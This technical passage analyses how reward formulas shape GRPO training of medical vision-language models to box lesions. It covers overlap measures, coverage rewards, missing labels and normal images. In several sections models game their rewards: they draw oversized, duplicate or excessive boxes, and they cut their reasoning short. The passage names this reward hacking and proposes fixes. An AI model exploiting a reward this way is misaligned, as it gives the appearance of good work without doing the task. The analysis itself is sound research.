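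Neither dataset includes figures for reader agreement by lesion size, so the ceiling for small lesions has to be estimated. If one reader's box extends 3 pixels beyond another's on every side, their IoU is 0.94 on a 200-pixel opacity but 0.59 on a 20-pixel nodule. A model that copied the second reader perfectly would therefore score only 0.59 against the first on the nodule. This assumes that readers differ by the same number of pixels at every lesion size. The ceiling is higher if they are more careful with small lesions.

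A model can exceed the level of agreement between experts by learning how one group of annotators draws boxes. Xu and colleagues, for example, report an average IoU of 79.0 on MS-CXR, but 0.43 is not the ceiling there, because different annotators drew those boxes and the phrases often give the location. Above the ceiling, a rising IoU mainly shows that the model is adopting a drawing convention. GRPO can speed this up. If one sampled box for the nodule exactly matches the first reader's and another exactly matches the second reader's, they score 1 and 0.59, and training pushes the model towards the first reader's margin even though both boxes match an expert's.

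### Healthy tissue inside the box

Even a box that every expert accepts can contain mostly healthy tissue. An oval lesion fills 79% of the box around it, but a diagonal strip of disease 20 pixels wide and 200 long fills 17% of its box, which is 156 pixels square. The model gets the full reward for reproducing that box, whether or not it can tell which part is diseased. A 50-pixel box placed on the middle of the strip would contain a higher proportion of diseased tissue, but its IoU would be 0.10.

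Some disease is too diffuse to mark with a useful box. For this reason, Prakash and colleagues drew no boxes for oedema (fluid spread through the lungs), so an overlap reward can't train a model to locate it in their data. For extensive disease, they let annotators draw one coarse box instead of marking every small focus.

The number of boxes can also depend on the reader's preference. In the same dataset, 461 of 1,497 examples had at least two separate regions of one finding. Suppose two patches, each 60 pixels square, lie side by side with a gap of 40 pixels. One reader draws two boxes, and a model draws a single box around both patches. The model's box has an IoU of 0.375 with either patch, so the soft-F1 reward is only 2 × 0.375 / 3, or 0.25, even though many radiologists would accept the answer.

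### Rewards that keep falling after a miss

Several measures from object detection distinguish a near miss from a distant one, which IoU cannot do.

**Generalized IoU (GIoU)** uses the smallest box that encloses both the model's box and the reference box. It subtracts the share of that enclosing box that neither of them fills:

GIoU = IoU − (enclosing area − total area covered) / enclosing area

It runs from 1 for identical boxes down towards −1 for small boxes far apart.

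**Distance-IoU (DIoU)** subtracts a penalty for the distance between the two centres:

DIoU = IoU − (distance between centres)² / (diagonal of the enclosing box)²

A further variant, complete IoU, adds a penalty for a difference in aspect ratio.

**Normalized Wasserstein distance (NWD)** treats each box as a bell-shaped cloud, centred on the box and as spread out as the box is large. It then measures how far one cloud would have to move and stretch to become the other. *A Normalized Gaussian Wasserstein Distance for Tiny Object Detection* (2021) introduced it for very small objects. For boxes, *Shape-IoU* (2023) writes it out in terms of the differences in centre position (Δx, Δy), width (Δw) and height (Δh):

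D = √(Δx² + Δy² + (Δw² + Δh²) / 4)

NWD = e^(−D / C)

C is a constant chosen for the dataset. Identical boxes score 1, and the score falls smoothly towards 0 with distance.

These measures reward different behaviour. The table compares four boxes with the same height as a 50 × 50 pixel lesion and level with it. Positions are in pixels to the right of the lesion's left edge, and C is 50.

| Model's box | IoU | GIoU | DIoU | NWD |
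|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right size, distant (200 to 250) | 0 | −0.60 | −0.62 | 0.02 |
| Right size, near miss (60 to 110) | 0 | −0.09 | −0.25 | 0.30 |
| Stretched towards the lesion (60 to 250) | 0 | −0.04 | −0.26 | 0.05 |
| Stretched over the lesion (0 to 250) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.06 |

All three measures score the near miss above the distant box. But GIoU scores the stretched box higher still, though it also misses the lesion and is nearly four times as wide. A model whose box starts far from the lesion can therefore raise its GIoU by enlarging the box instead of moving it. DIoU scores the near miss and the stretched box about equally. NWD scores the near miss clearly higher than the stretched box, and well above the large box that covers the lesion. Whether that last ranking is right depends on the use, since someone reading the scan would find the lesion inside the large box but not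 inside the near miss.

NWD also changes how size affects the score. With C at 50, a 5-pixel shift scores 0.90 on both the 20-pixel nodule and the 200-pixel opacity. NWD is designed to score equal shifts equally, but this is a drawback for larger errors. A 60-pixel shift scores 0.30 in both cases, although the box misses the nodule by 40 pixels while still having an IoU of 0.54 with the opacity.

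*Evidence-Grounded Trustworthy Multimodal Reasoning and Evaluation Benchmark in Complex Urban Scenes* (2026) bases a reinforcement learning reward for street scenes on the Wasserstein distance, because IoU doesn't indicate which way to move a box that misses its target, and most boxes miss early in training. The same argument applies to small lesions, where boxes may keep missing for much longer.

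### MedMO's mix of overlap and corner distance

*MedMO* combines GIoU with the distance between corresponding corners. Its reward works as follows.

1. For each pair of a model's box and a reference box, the program adds up the absolute differences between their four coordinates. It divides the sum by twice the image diagonal to get the corner distance, L1.
2. The Hungarian algorithm pairs the boxes one to one so that the total of 5 × L1 + 2 × (1 − GIoU) is as low as possible.
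3. Each pair gets a score from 0 to 1, with L1 capped at 1:

score = [5 × (1 − L1) + 2 × (GIoU + 1) / 2] / 7

4. The program adds up the scores, divides by the number of reference boxes and subtracts optional penalties for missed and extra boxes. It then limits the result to between 0 and 1.

This reward penalizes location errors on small lesions much less than IoU does. In an image 1,000 pixels square, a predicted box that is 5 pixels too far to one side gets a reward of 0.94 on a 20-pixel nodule and 0.99 on a 200-pixel opacity, while the IoUs are 0.60 and 0.95.

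It is also generous to boxes that miss. Take the distant box from the table, which is 50 pixels square and 200 pixels from where it should be. Its coordinates differ from the reference by 400 pixels in total, so L1 is 400 / 2,828, or 0.14. GIoU is −0.60. The score is (5 × 0.86 + 2 × 0.20) / 7, or 0.67, for a box that doesn't touch the lesion. The near miss earns 0.81, and the box stretched over the lesion 0.84. For a 50-pixel lesion in the centre of the image, even a box around the whole image earns 0.38. (In the main text of the paper, a small 2 follows the final formula. It is probably a footnote mark, because the appendix has no square there. If it were a square, the distant box would earn 0.45.)

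The appendix, however, defines the image's height and width by the furthest extent of the reference boxes, not by the image itself. The same 200-pixel miss then receives a reward of 0.59 if the lesion runs from 500 to 550 pixels in both directions, but only 0.10 if it runs from 100 to 150. The penalty for a given error would therefore depend on how close the lesion is to the top left corner, which has no medical meaning.

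The high floor does no harm when every answer in a GRPO group contains one box, because the distant box still scores lower than the near miss. The floor matters when the number of boxes varies. If there is a lesion, an answer without a box scores 0, so even a wildly misplaced box scores far higher than none. (Images without any reference box follow a separate rule.) The paper sets both penalties for extra boxes to zero by default, so a model with two candidate locations could draw a box at each and get the full reward without using an oversized box.

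The floor also makes the training curve hard to interpret. The average box reward rose from almost zero to about 0.45 in the first 100 steps and then stayed between 0.42 and 0.45. A single box could get that much reward without touching its lesion. However, the average can't be converted into a typical error, because some of the answers had to locate several lesions.

During this stage of training, IoU rose from 8.8 to 13.3 out of 100 on the NIH chest X-rays, from 38.5 to 38.9 on DeepLesion and from 54.6 to 55.0 on images of bacteria. The paper reports no run with a plain IoU reward, so the contribution of GIoU and corner distance is unknown. IoU rose most on the chest X-rays, where boxes overlapped least at the start. This is consistent with the idea that a distance signal helps when most boxes miss, but the chest X-rays also had the most room for improvement.

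Yan and colleagues also use corner distance in MedReasoner, but they divide it by the diagonal of the reference box. A 200-pixel shift is then 2.8 diagonals for a 50-pixel lesion and 0.7 for a 200-pixel one. Like IoU, this measure is relative to the lesion's size, but it also reflects how far away a box is when it misses the lesion entirely. A separate scale term compares the two boxes' areas and aspect ratios on a logarithmic scale. It penalizes a box with four times the reference area as much as one with a quarter of it, which removes the advantage of drawing boxes too large.

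### Rewarding coverage alone

Another response to the strictness of IoU is to ignore excess area. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *MedForge*, built a model that detects tampered scans, in which an image editor has added or removed a lesion. The model first draws a box around the suspicious region and then explains its verdict. They wanted the explanation to refer to the right region and did not need a tight box, so they reward coverage:

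coverage = area shared with the reference box / area of the reference box

reward = 1 / (1 + e^(−k × (coverage − τ)))

The second formula is an S-shaped curve. The reward reaches one half when coverage equals τ, and k sets how steeply it rises there. The formula doesn't include the area of the predicted box, so a box around the whole image always gets the maximum reward.

Ranking boxes by coverage can reverse their ranking by IoU. In the heel example, a coverage reward would be higher for the oversized box than for the tight one, because the oversized box covers slightly more of the reference. The results of Yao and colleagues show the same reversal between models. The 4-billion-parameter version of MedGemma, Google's medical model, covered 77.7% of the lesion on average without training on their data, while their own trained model covered 52.4%. But MedGemma's average IoU was 4.2, compared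 with 38.2 for the trained model.

Chen and colleagues checked whether their model had learned to draw huge boxes. On 20,000 tampered images that it had correctly identified, the mean IoU was 0.3155 and the median 0.2506, and 27.2% of boxes had an IoU above 0.5. They conclude that reward hacking doesn't dominate, though they accept that the formula allows oversized boxes. The figures do rule out the crudest form of reward hacking, drawing boxes around whole images, because the edited regions took up 4% to 6% of the image on average and such boxes would have had a mean IoU of about 0.05.

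The predicted boxes may still be moderately oversized. A box that contained the whole edit and had four times its area would score 0.25, almost exactly the median, but so would many misplaced boxes. Reporting coverage and box area separately would distinguish the two cases.

The coverage reward had little effect on IoU. Mean IoU was 0.30 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.31 after reinforcement learning with the coverage reward, and 0.29 after reinforcement learning without it. The reinforcement learning stage used only 10,000 images and started from a model that already drew boxes, so it may have been too short to show what the reward encourages over time.

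Chen and colleagues suggest adding a penalty for area. One general way to do this gives excess and missed area different weights:

reward = shared area / (shared area + a × excess area + b × missed area)

The reward equals IoU when a and b are both 1, and coverage when a is 0 and b is 1. If a is 0.2 and b stays at 1, the oversized heel box earns 0.56 and the tight one 0.84. The tight box again ranks higher, as it should, and excess area still lowers the reward less than missing part of the lesion does. A developer who considers a cut-off tumour worse than a generous margin can set b higher than a.

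### Outlines and points

A mask outlines the lesion itself, which avoids the problem of healthy tissue inside the box. *CORE-Seg* (2026) trains a medical model with GRPO to produce masks and rewards their Dice overlap with the reference. This overlap is often near zero early in training, so the reward first relies on the GIoU of the boxes around the two masks, then shifts to pixel-level overlap as the masks improve. A separate reward for the model's boxes penalizes missed lesions and false positives.

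But a mask reward is more sensitive to small errors when disease is thin. If the model's outline of the diagonal strip is 5 pixels off across its width, the masks have an IoU of 0.60, the same as for a 20-pixel nodule, while the boxes around the two outlines still have an IoU of 0.91. A mask reward therefore needs reference masks with edges accurate to a few pixels, which are harder to get than boxes.

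Points require much less agreement about a lesion's edges than boxes do. Yan and colleagues reward MedReasoner for placing its two points close to two reference points. A reader may need only a point to find a 20-pixel nodule, but a point doesn't show how far a larger lesion extends.

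## What does the reward teach when a finding is unlabelled or the image is normal?

Every reward described so far treats the reference boxes as a complete list of the abnormalities in an image, but they often aren't. An unlabelled finding is a real abnormality for which the dataset has no reference box, so a program that compares boxes scores a correct box around it the same as a mistake. A normal image has no reference boxes, so IoU is undefined and the developer has to choose the reward.

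### One image, two findings, one reference box

Suppose a chest X-ray shows a lung nodule and fluid around the lung, but the annotator boxed only the nodule. Suppose also that the model can box either the nodule alone or both findings, and that every box it draws is exactly right.

Four of the rewards for sets of boxes score these answers differently. Soft-F1 divides twice the matched overlap by the number of boxes on both sides. The TARS reward of Park and colleagues divides the matched overlap by the larger of the two counts. With its default settings, *MedMO* averages over the reference boxes and ignores extra ones. Huang and colleagues also average over the reference boxes in ARIVE, but subtract 0.05 for each box beyond the reference count. (ARIVE's boxes mark anatomical regions, but the same formula could score findings.)

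| Reward | Nodule only | Nodule and fluid |
|---|---|---|
| Soft-F1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| TARS | 1 | 0.50 |
| Mean over reference boxes | 1 | 1 |
| Mean over reference boxes, minus 0.05 per excess box | 1 | 0.95 |

The answer with both findings is the better reading of the image, yet three of the four rewards score it lower.

GRPO can turn even the 0.05 penalty into a strong signal. If half of the sampled answers contain the second box and the answers are otherwise identical, those with the second box get an advantage of −1 and the others get +1, whether the gap in reward is 0.05 or 0.5. In practice the boxes also differ in placement, which raises the group's standard deviation and makes a small penalty matter less than a large one.

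### When does an extra box pay?

During training, the model's input doesn't show which findings the annotator boxed, so the model can only learn how often a given kind of finding has a reference box. Let S be the total IoU of the matched pairs, P the number of boxes the model has drawn, and G the number of reference boxes. An extra box matches a reference box with probability q and, when it matches, has expected IoU u.

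soft-F1 without the extra box = 2S / (P + G)

average soft-F1 with the extra box = 2(S + q × u) / (P + G + 1)

The second expression is larger than the first when q × u, the extra box's chance of matching multiplied by its expected IoU, is greater than S / (P + G), which is half the current score. If the expected IoU is 0.6, the chance of matching must exceed 67% when the current score is 0.8, but only 33% when it is 0.4. As a model improves on the obvious findings, it therefore needs to be more certain of a doubtful finding before adding a box for it raises the expected score.

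The rule treats G as known, but G is larger when the doubtful finding has a reference box. The calculation for the nodule and the fluid can account for this. The table assumes that the nodule certainly has a reference box and that the model boxes it perfectly. It shows how likely the fluid must be to have a reference box before drawing the second box increases the expected reward.

| Reward | Formula | If u is 1 | If u is 0.7 |
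|---|---|---|---|
| Soft-F1 | 2 / (1 + 3u) | 50% | 65% |
| TARS | 1 / (1 + u) | 50% | 59% |
| Mean over reference boxes | any chance above 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Mean, minus 0.05 per excess box | 0.1 / (u + 0.1) | 9% | 13% |

TARS penalises reporting an unlabelled finding more than soft-F1 does, but it also penalises missing a labelled one more, so it is slightly less strict overall.

Under soft-F1, reporting a finding that is hard to outline may never raise the reward. If the fluid certainly has a reference box, the score without the second box is 0.67, so the second box must have an IoU above 0.33 to raise it. In the dataset of Prakash and colleagues, two radiologists' boxes for pneumothorax had an average IoU of about 0.31 on the later images. A model that boxed a pneumothorax as well as the second radiologist did would therefore lose reward, on average, by adding that box to an answer that already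 had one perfect box. TARS avoids this because, while the model has drawn fewer boxes than the reference contains, adding a matching box can raise its score but not lower it.

Missing labels further raise the confidence the model needs before it gains by drawing the second box. The chance that a finding has a reference box is the model's confidence that the finding is real, multiplied by the share of real findings that have a box. The next table gives the confidence needed under soft-F1.

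| Share of real findings with a reference box | Confidence needed if u is 1 | Confidence needed if u is 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 65% |
| 90% | 56% | 72% |
| 75% | 67% | 86% |
| 50% | never pays | never pays |

If annotators box only half of the real findings of some kind, a model that has already boxed one finding perfectly gains no reward on average by also boxing a finding of that kind, even when it is certain the finding is real. If annotators usually box large masses and leave out small nodules, the model learns to do the same.

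These thresholds apply to training that maximizes the average reward, as in the version of GRPO that Hou and colleagues use, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the rewards. Ordinary GRPO does, which shrinks large differences in reward, enlarges small ones and moves the thresholds towards 50%. Under the formula with the 0.05 penalty, the model therefore becomes considerably more cautious than it would be with the 9% threshold in the table. The shift doesn't help in the last row, where at most half of the images would favour the second box.

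### How many findings have no reference box?

DeepLesion, a collection of CT scans with measured lesions, is the best-documented case of missing labels. It has 32,735 labelled lesions from 10,594 scans, but *Lesion-Harvester* (Cai, Harrison and colleagues, 2020) estimates that half of the dataset's lesions have no label. Clinicians typically marked only a few lesions per scan, because the guidelines for tracking tumours don't require them to measure every one and they rarely have time to. Each mark also covers only one slice, although the lesion usually continues into the slices above and below.

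The estimate of one half applies to whole stretches of a scan. A model given only the marked slice is exposed to fewer unmarked lesions, because some lie on other slices. But Cai and colleagues also show marked and unmarked lesions in the same slice, as in the example of the nodule and the fluid.

UMed-LVLM was trained on DeepLesion images, which are incompletely labelled, with a reward for a single box. If a slice shows two equally conspicuous lesions and the clinician measured only one, a model that recognizes both must still choose, and a perfect box around the unmeasured lesion gets an IoU of 0. The reward therefore teaches the model both what lesions look like and which ones clinicians tend to measure. That may be useful for tracking tumours, but it is a poor basis for a tool meant to find lesions that clinicians overlook.

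ChestX-ray8, another source of UMed-LVLM's images, has a different kind of gap in its labels. The radiologist who drew its boxes was given each image with the name of one disease and boxed only that disease. The boxes cover only eight diseases, so the absence of other boxes doesn't show that the rest of the image is normal. The missing boxes matter when the prompt asks for every abnormality, but they do little harm when it names the disease, as in MedGround-R1, because the model is then asked to box only that disease.

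VinDr-CXR comes closer to labelling every finding. Its radiologists drew boxes around 22 types of finding, including a catch-all for other lesions. The findings left unlabelled are mainly those the radiologists missed or didn't think worth boxing.

Written reports also omit findings. Huang and colleagues compared ARIVE with Qwen3.5, a much larger general model that they didn't train on their data. ARIVE scored higher on every automated measure of clinical content, but a radiologist who didn't know which model wrote each report gave the two models almost the same average grade, 3.47 for ARIVE and 3.51 for Qwen3.5. Qwen3.5's reports contained 216 mentions of observations absent from the reference reports, compared with 66 in ARIVE's. Huang and colleagues suggest that the radiologist accepted some of these extra observations, since the reference reports averaged only 3.88. The comparison can't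 separate the effect of the reward from the effect of supervised fine-tuning on the same reports, which would also teach a model to leave out what radiologists leave out.

### Filling the gaps, or not counting them

The direct remedy is to label everything, but Cai and colleagues consider that infeasible for all of DeepLesion. They fully annotated about 5% of the data and used it to search the rest automatically:

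1. A detector trained on the existing marks proposes as many possible lesions as it can, including many false ones.
2. A second network learns to tell real lesions from false proposals. Its false examples come from the fully annotated scans, where any proposal without a matching mark really is wrong.
3. The second network sorts the proposals from the remaining scans into probable lesions and probable mistakes.
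4. Both groups go back into the detector's training, and the process repeats.

This found 9,805 further lesions at a precision of 90%. Detectors trained with the added labels gained 7 to 10% in average precision.

If as many lesions were missing as marked, the procedure's 9,805 candidates, at 90% precision, would cover only about a quarter of the missing ones and raise the labelled share from half to a little over 60%. With perfect boxes, a model could then gain under soft-F1 by reporting a second lesion, but it would still need high confidence, about 80%. The 10% of new labels that are false would also cause an overlap reward to reinforce boxes drawn around them.

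Cai and colleagues tested the new labels on supervised detectors, but the labels could also be used with an overlap reward, which can take any box as a reference.

Another approach is to stop counting unmatched boxes as errors where the labels are unreliable. Cai and colleagues describe two earlier methods of this kind for supervised detectors. In one, a proposed box counts as a negative example only if it overlaps a labelled lesion by at least 0.1, so the detector learns nothing from the unlabelled parts of the image. The other gives more weight to proposals that overlap more with the labelled lesions. Cai and colleagues object that both methods discard most of the true negatives, such as normal vessels and bowel that resemble lesions, and a detector needs these to learn what isn't a lesion.

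The same objection is stronger in reinforcement learning. A reward that ignores every unmatched box is the mean over the reference boxes, so an extra box can't lower the score.

### Boxes at every candidate

Shen and colleagues used GRPO to train a 3-billion-parameter model to find several kinds of object in everyday photographs. Their first reward, mean average precision, did not penalise extra boxes, and the model drew far too many, with little relation to what was in the picture. They describe this as reward hacking.

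Average precision is a reasonable measure for a whole test set with confidence scores, but it is easy to exploit on single images. Wrong boxes ranked below the last correct one don't lower it. Standard evaluation software also skips any category that has no reference box in the data being scored, here a single image. If the prompt lists ten kinds of object and the photograph contains two, boxes for the other eight do not lower the score.

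The correction multiplies the average precision by a factor that depends on the number of boxes:

reward = average precision × min(1, number of reference boxes / number of model's boxes)

If the image has two reference boxes and the model draws ten, it keeps a fifth of its score. With this reward, the model reached an average precision of 21.1 on COCO, compared with 17.8 after supervised fine-tuning. On a harder detection benchmark, the scores were 31.0 and 26.5. Shen and colleagues report that the penalty for extra boxes itself helped. They also noticed that the model began to reason about whether an object was present before it gave any boxes.

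A model can also exploit a reward by drawing duplicate boxes. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *An LMM for Precisely Grounding Elements in Documents*, trained a model to find words and paragraphs on a page. They criticize an earlier reward that takes the best overlap for each reference box and averages the results. Under that reward, five nearly identical boxes around one reference box earn the full reward, although four are redundant. Their reward pairs predicted and reference boxes one to one and calculates the share of pairs above an IoU threshold. It then subtracts the difference between the numbers of predicted and reference boxes, divided by the number of predicted boxes. The five boxes earn 1 − 4/5, or 0.2.

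MedMO also matches boxes one to one, but its default settings would still not penalise the four redundant boxes, so one-to-one matching alone would not have solved the problem.

A model has a more legitimate reason to draw extra boxes on a medical image when the lesion's location is uncertain. Suppose an image has one labelled lesion that is equally likely to be in any of four separate places. The model can box one place or all four, and a box in the right place matches the label exactly. The table shows the average reward for each choice.

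| Reward | One box | Four boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Mean over reference boxes | 0.25 | 1 |
| Mean, minus 0.05 per excess box | 0.25 | 0.85 |
| Soft-F1 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| TARS | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Share of matched pairs, minus count penalty (Lu and colleagues) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Average precision × count factor (Shen and colleagues) | 0.25 | 0.13 |

(The last row assumes that the software ranks boxes in the order the model lists them.)

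Soft-F1 favours four boxes here even though three of them are certain to be wrong. Under the reporting rule, a further box is worth adding because its 25% chance of matching is easily more than half the average score of 0.25 for one box. Soft-F1 therefore encourages guesses when the model has nothing better to report, although it discourages reporting a certain but often unlabelled finding alongside an easy one. TARS is neutral between one box and four, and only the reward of Shen and colleagues clearly favours a single guess.

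However, a count penalty brings back the original problem. In the example of the nodule and the fluid, the rewards of Shen and colleagues and of Lu and colleagues both fall from 1 to 0.5 when the model adds the correct but unlabelled box. This is less of a problem for everyday photographs and documents, because labelling every dog or every paragraph is much easier than labelling every lesion.

One compromise is to set the penalty for an excess box according to how complete the labels are. Suppose the reward is the mean IoU over the reference boxes minus this penalty, and the developer wants the model to report a second finding whenever it is at least 50% confident. With an expected IoU of 0.7, the penalty should be 0.35 if every finding has a reference box and about 0.12 if only half do. These values hold only if GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, and the developer must estimate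 what share of each kind of finding is labelled.

Another option is to use different reward formulas for different images. Fully annotated scans, such as the 5% of DeepLesion that Cai and colleagues used for their search, could use soft-F1 or TARS, while all others use the mean over reference boxes. The two formulas don't need a common scale because GRPO compares answers only within an image. The fully annotated scans would train the model not to guess, and the model would not lose reward for boxing unlabelled lesions in the others. But only 5% of the images would discourage guessing, while the rest would reward it, so the fully annotated images would probably have to appear more often in training.

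### What a model earns on a normal image

Soft-F1 and the TARS reward are both 0 when the model draws boxes on an image that has no reference box. If it draws no boxes, both formulas divide zero by zero, so the developer has to choose the reward. If that reward is 0, every answer gets the same reward and the model learns nothing from the image under GRPO. Setting it to 1 rewards the model for drawing no boxes on normal images.

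Whether the reward favours drawing a box depends on how certain the model is. Suppose the model detects one possible lesion and estimates a probability p that it has a reference box. The expected reward is p × u for drawing a box, where u is the expected IoU if a reference box exists, and 1 − p for drawing none. Drawing a box is therefore better when p is greater than 1 / (1 + u), which is 59% for an expected IoU of 0.7 and 67% for 0.5. If the developer leaves normal images out of training, every image contains a lesion, and drawing a box always has the higher expected reward.

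Even if a correct empty answer earns a reward of 1, training can reinforce it only when the model produces it. If the model gives an empty answer for a normal image 1% of the time, 92% of groups of eight answers will contain no empty answer, and all eight will earn 0. Supervised fine-tuning on some normal images would solve this by making the model give empty answers more often.

MedMO gives any answer about an image without reference boxes a box reward of 0.5, whether the model draws no boxes or twenty. The paper calls this a neutral reward. Because it is constant within each group, GRPO subtracts it entirely, so the box reward doesn't discourage the model from drawing boxes on these images. The optional penalty for extra boxes doesn't apply to these images either. On images with a lesion, an answer without a box gets 0 and almost any box gets more, so across the whole training set the box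 reward favours drawing a box every time. MedMO also has a reward for correct labels, which may counteract this if it scores normal images.

When the reference contains no lesion, FOLTMed deducts a penalty proportional to the square root of the number of predicted boxes. If the penalty for one box is c, it is 2c for four boxes and 3c for nine, so each further box adds less than the last. Hou and colleagues chose this form to discourage invented lesions without letting the penalty dominate the reward.

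Whether the penalty is large enough depends on c, which the paper doesn't give. The other terms favour drawing a box. With the values and weights given earlier, drawing a box on an image with a lesion changes the reward by 0.45 × IoU − 0.04 compared with drawing none. On an image without a lesion, it lowers the reward by 0.3 × c. The table shows how confident the model must be that the reference has a lesion before drawing a box with an IoU of 0.5 raises the expected reward, assuming that an empty answer about a normal image gets a box reward of 0.

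| Charge for one invented box (c) | Confidence needed |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 14% |
| 0.5 | 45% |
| 1.0 | 62% |

With a small c, the model would draw boxes on many normal images. The format reward adds 0.1 for including a box only when the reference also has one, so it doesn't directly reward invented boxes. But it doesn't penalize them either, so the whole penalty has to come from c.

In FOLTMed, a reference answer without a box doesn't always mean that the image is normal. Hou and colleagues asked ChatGPT 5.2, which wrote the reference answers, to include boxes selectively, and some questions were simple ones about anatomy. If the model draws a box around a real lesion that the reference answer doesn't mention, it receives the same penalty as it would for inventing one.

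Phrase grounding avoids normal images by assuming that the finding exists. A prompt such as "enlarged lymph node near the left lung" doesn't allow the answer that there is no such node. MedGround-R1's format reward reinforces this assumption because it requires a readable box, so a correct answer that the finding is absent would lose both the format reward and the overlap reward. Training on such prompts can improve box placement without teaching the model to reject a prompt when the finding is absent.

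The prompts of Shen and colleagues list the objects to look for and tell the model to answer "None" if the image contains none of them. A medical version could pair some X-rays with findings they don't show and give the full reward for "None". The developer would need images on which a radiologist had ruled the finding out, because a missing box in ChestX-ray8 doesn't show that a disease is absent.

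### Rewarding the list of findings

A reward can also leave boxes out and score only which findings the model names. Myronenko, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis*, used this approach with GRPO to train NV-Reason-CXR-3B. The model writes out its reasoning about a chest X-ray and then lists findings from a set of 14 labels. Twelve are abnormalities, one is for support devices such as tubes, and one is "No Finding". The reward applies the idea of IoU to lists:

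reward = labels in both lists / labels in either list

A normal image now has a correct answer, "No Finding". The model earns 1 for giving that label alone and 0 for naming only a disease. It can't gain by hedging, because an answer that lists both "No Finding" and pneumonia earns 0.5 whichever of the two is right, while choosing the more likely one earns at least 0.5 on average.

Myronenko and colleagues found that, on easy images, this reward quickly taught the model to cut its reasoning short once it had the right list. The model skipped the airways, bones and other normal structures that a radiologist would check. To discourage this, they added a penalty that grows steadily as an answer falls below 400 tokens. A correct "No Finding" in 100 tokens loses 0.75 of its reward of 1. The penalty depends only on length, so it doesn't verify that the model examined those structures.

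The team trained the model on MIMIC-CXR and tested it on 518 X-rays from a different hospital, which radiologists had labelled by hand. The model's F1 for "No Finding" was 79.5 out of 100. The average over all 14 labels was 60.0, with 47.1 for lung lesions and 20.0 for fractures. The model went through supervised fine-tuning before GRPO, so these results don't show how much the reward contributed to recognizing normal images.

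Unlabelled findings are still a problem when the reward scores labels. If the reference list contains only the nodule and the model correctly names both the nodule and the fluid, the reward is 1/2, the same as under TARS. Software extracted the training labels from radiology reports, so anything the radiologist left out of the report is missing from the labels. The main advantage of scoring labels is that many more images, including normal ones, can contribute to training. MIMIC-CXR has reports for 227,827 studies, whereas MS-CXR has only 1,153 boxed phrases.

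The drawback is that the reward no longer depends on location. In a small test with two radiologists and ten X-rays, a list of labels without an explanation saved the radiologists almost no time. They said they still had to search the image to find and describe each abnormality.

Training can combine the two kinds of reward. ARIVE has an overlap reward for anatomical regions and separate rewards for the findings named in its reasoning and in its final report. It normalizes each reward within the group before averaging them. Using anatomical regions also reduces the problem of normal images, because a healthy heart or lung can still have a reference box. Removing the overlap reward worsened every outcome Huang and colleagues measured. Removing the reward for findings in the final report improved the boxes, but it reduced the accuracy of those findings more than removing any other single reward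 did.

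## Does a well-placed box mean the model has understood the finding?

A model can select the right part of an image and still describe it wrongly. Huang and colleagues show an X-ray on which ARIVE selected the heart region and called the heart mildly enlarged, although the radiologist's report mentions no enlargement. An overlap reward can't penalize that mistake, because IoU compares only coordinates. Developers still hope that learning where to look will also improve a model's diagnoses, and UMed-LVLM and VRFT-Aug provide the most direct evidence that it does.

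### Diagnosis in UMed-LVLM

Zhou and colleagues tested diagnosis on 1,164 images from their five collections. They counted an answer as correct if its text contained the name of the right category. The table gives the mean accuracy, with each collection weighted equally.

| Training | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 0.67 |
| Supervised fine-tuning and standard PPO | 0.69 |
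| Supervised fine-tuning and all three rewards | 0.75 |
| Same, without the overlap reward | 0.72 |
| Same, without the attention reward | 0.71 |

Adding the reward stage raised accuracy by 8 points, and removing the overlap reward reduced that gain by 3 points. With test sets of this size, each mean has a standard error of about 1 point, so the 3-point drop is probably more than sampling noise, but the paper doesn't report how much results vary between training runs. The attention reward may have helped simply because its formula, as printed, counts the words that name an abnormality, and an answer that names more abnormalities is more likely to include the right one.

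The gains extended to data the model had not trained on. When Zhou and colleagues left the tuberculosis X-rays out of training, UMed-LVLM scored 0.57 on them, compared with 0.30 for the version trained with standard PPO. When they left out DeepLesion, the scores were 0.42 and 0.22.

In another experiment, the researchers inserted boxes with a chosen IoU while the model was generating its answer. Accuracy rose with the IoU of the inserted box and levelled off above about 0.6. This is good evidence that the diagnosis depends partly on the box. It also suggests that a rough location is enough, and that raising IoU from 0.6 to 0.9 would improve diagnosis very little in this system.

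An inserted box shows the model that the image contains an abnormality, and roughly where and how large it is, which the model would otherwise have to find for itself. Three of the five collections (kidney stones, tuberculosis and endoscopy) have only one category each, so once the model knows that a kidney scan contains something abnormal, "stone" is the only correct answer. DeepLesion has nine categories, but they are mainly parts of the body, such as the lung, liver and pelvis, so the position of the box can be almost enough to identify the label.

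A correct box can reveal a lot about the answer. GPT-4V had no training on these data, yet its mean accuracy rose from 0.31 to 0.72 when it received the correct box. Its accuracy rose from 0.36 to 0.95 on kidney stones and from 0.19 to 0.81 on tuberculosis, but only from 0.18 to 0.32 on the general chest X-rays, where it had to tell several diseases apart.

Those chest X-rays are therefore the best test of whether the rewards improved diagnosis. UMed-LVLM scored 0.37 on them, compared with 0.28 after supervised fine-tuning alone. The gain is modest evidence of a link, and it reflects all three rewards together.

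### Learning location before diagnosis

Yang, Yu and colleagues separated the two skills more cleanly in VRFT-Aug. They used GRPO to train a 3-billion-parameter model to draw boxes around skin lesions in HAM10000. They then asked the model, which had not been trained on diagnoses, to choose the type of lesion from a list of seven.

| Training | Diagnostic accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 20.6 |
| GRPO on the diagnoses | 43.3 |
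| GRPO on the boxes only | 55.9 |

Supervised training on boxes also improved diagnosis, but by less. Accuracy after GRPO kept rising as the number of box examples grew, as one would expect if the model were learning something useful about lesions.

Training on boxes surprisingly beat training on the diagnoses themselves, and the mix of lesions in HAM10000 may explain part of it. Ordinary moles make up 6,705 of its 10,015 images. If the test set has the same mix, a model that always answered "mole" would score about 67%, more than any version in the table. Training on boxes may therefore have changed which label the model gives most often without making it better at telling lesions apart. Averaging the accuracy over the seven lesion types would help settle this, because always giving the same answer would then score only 14%.

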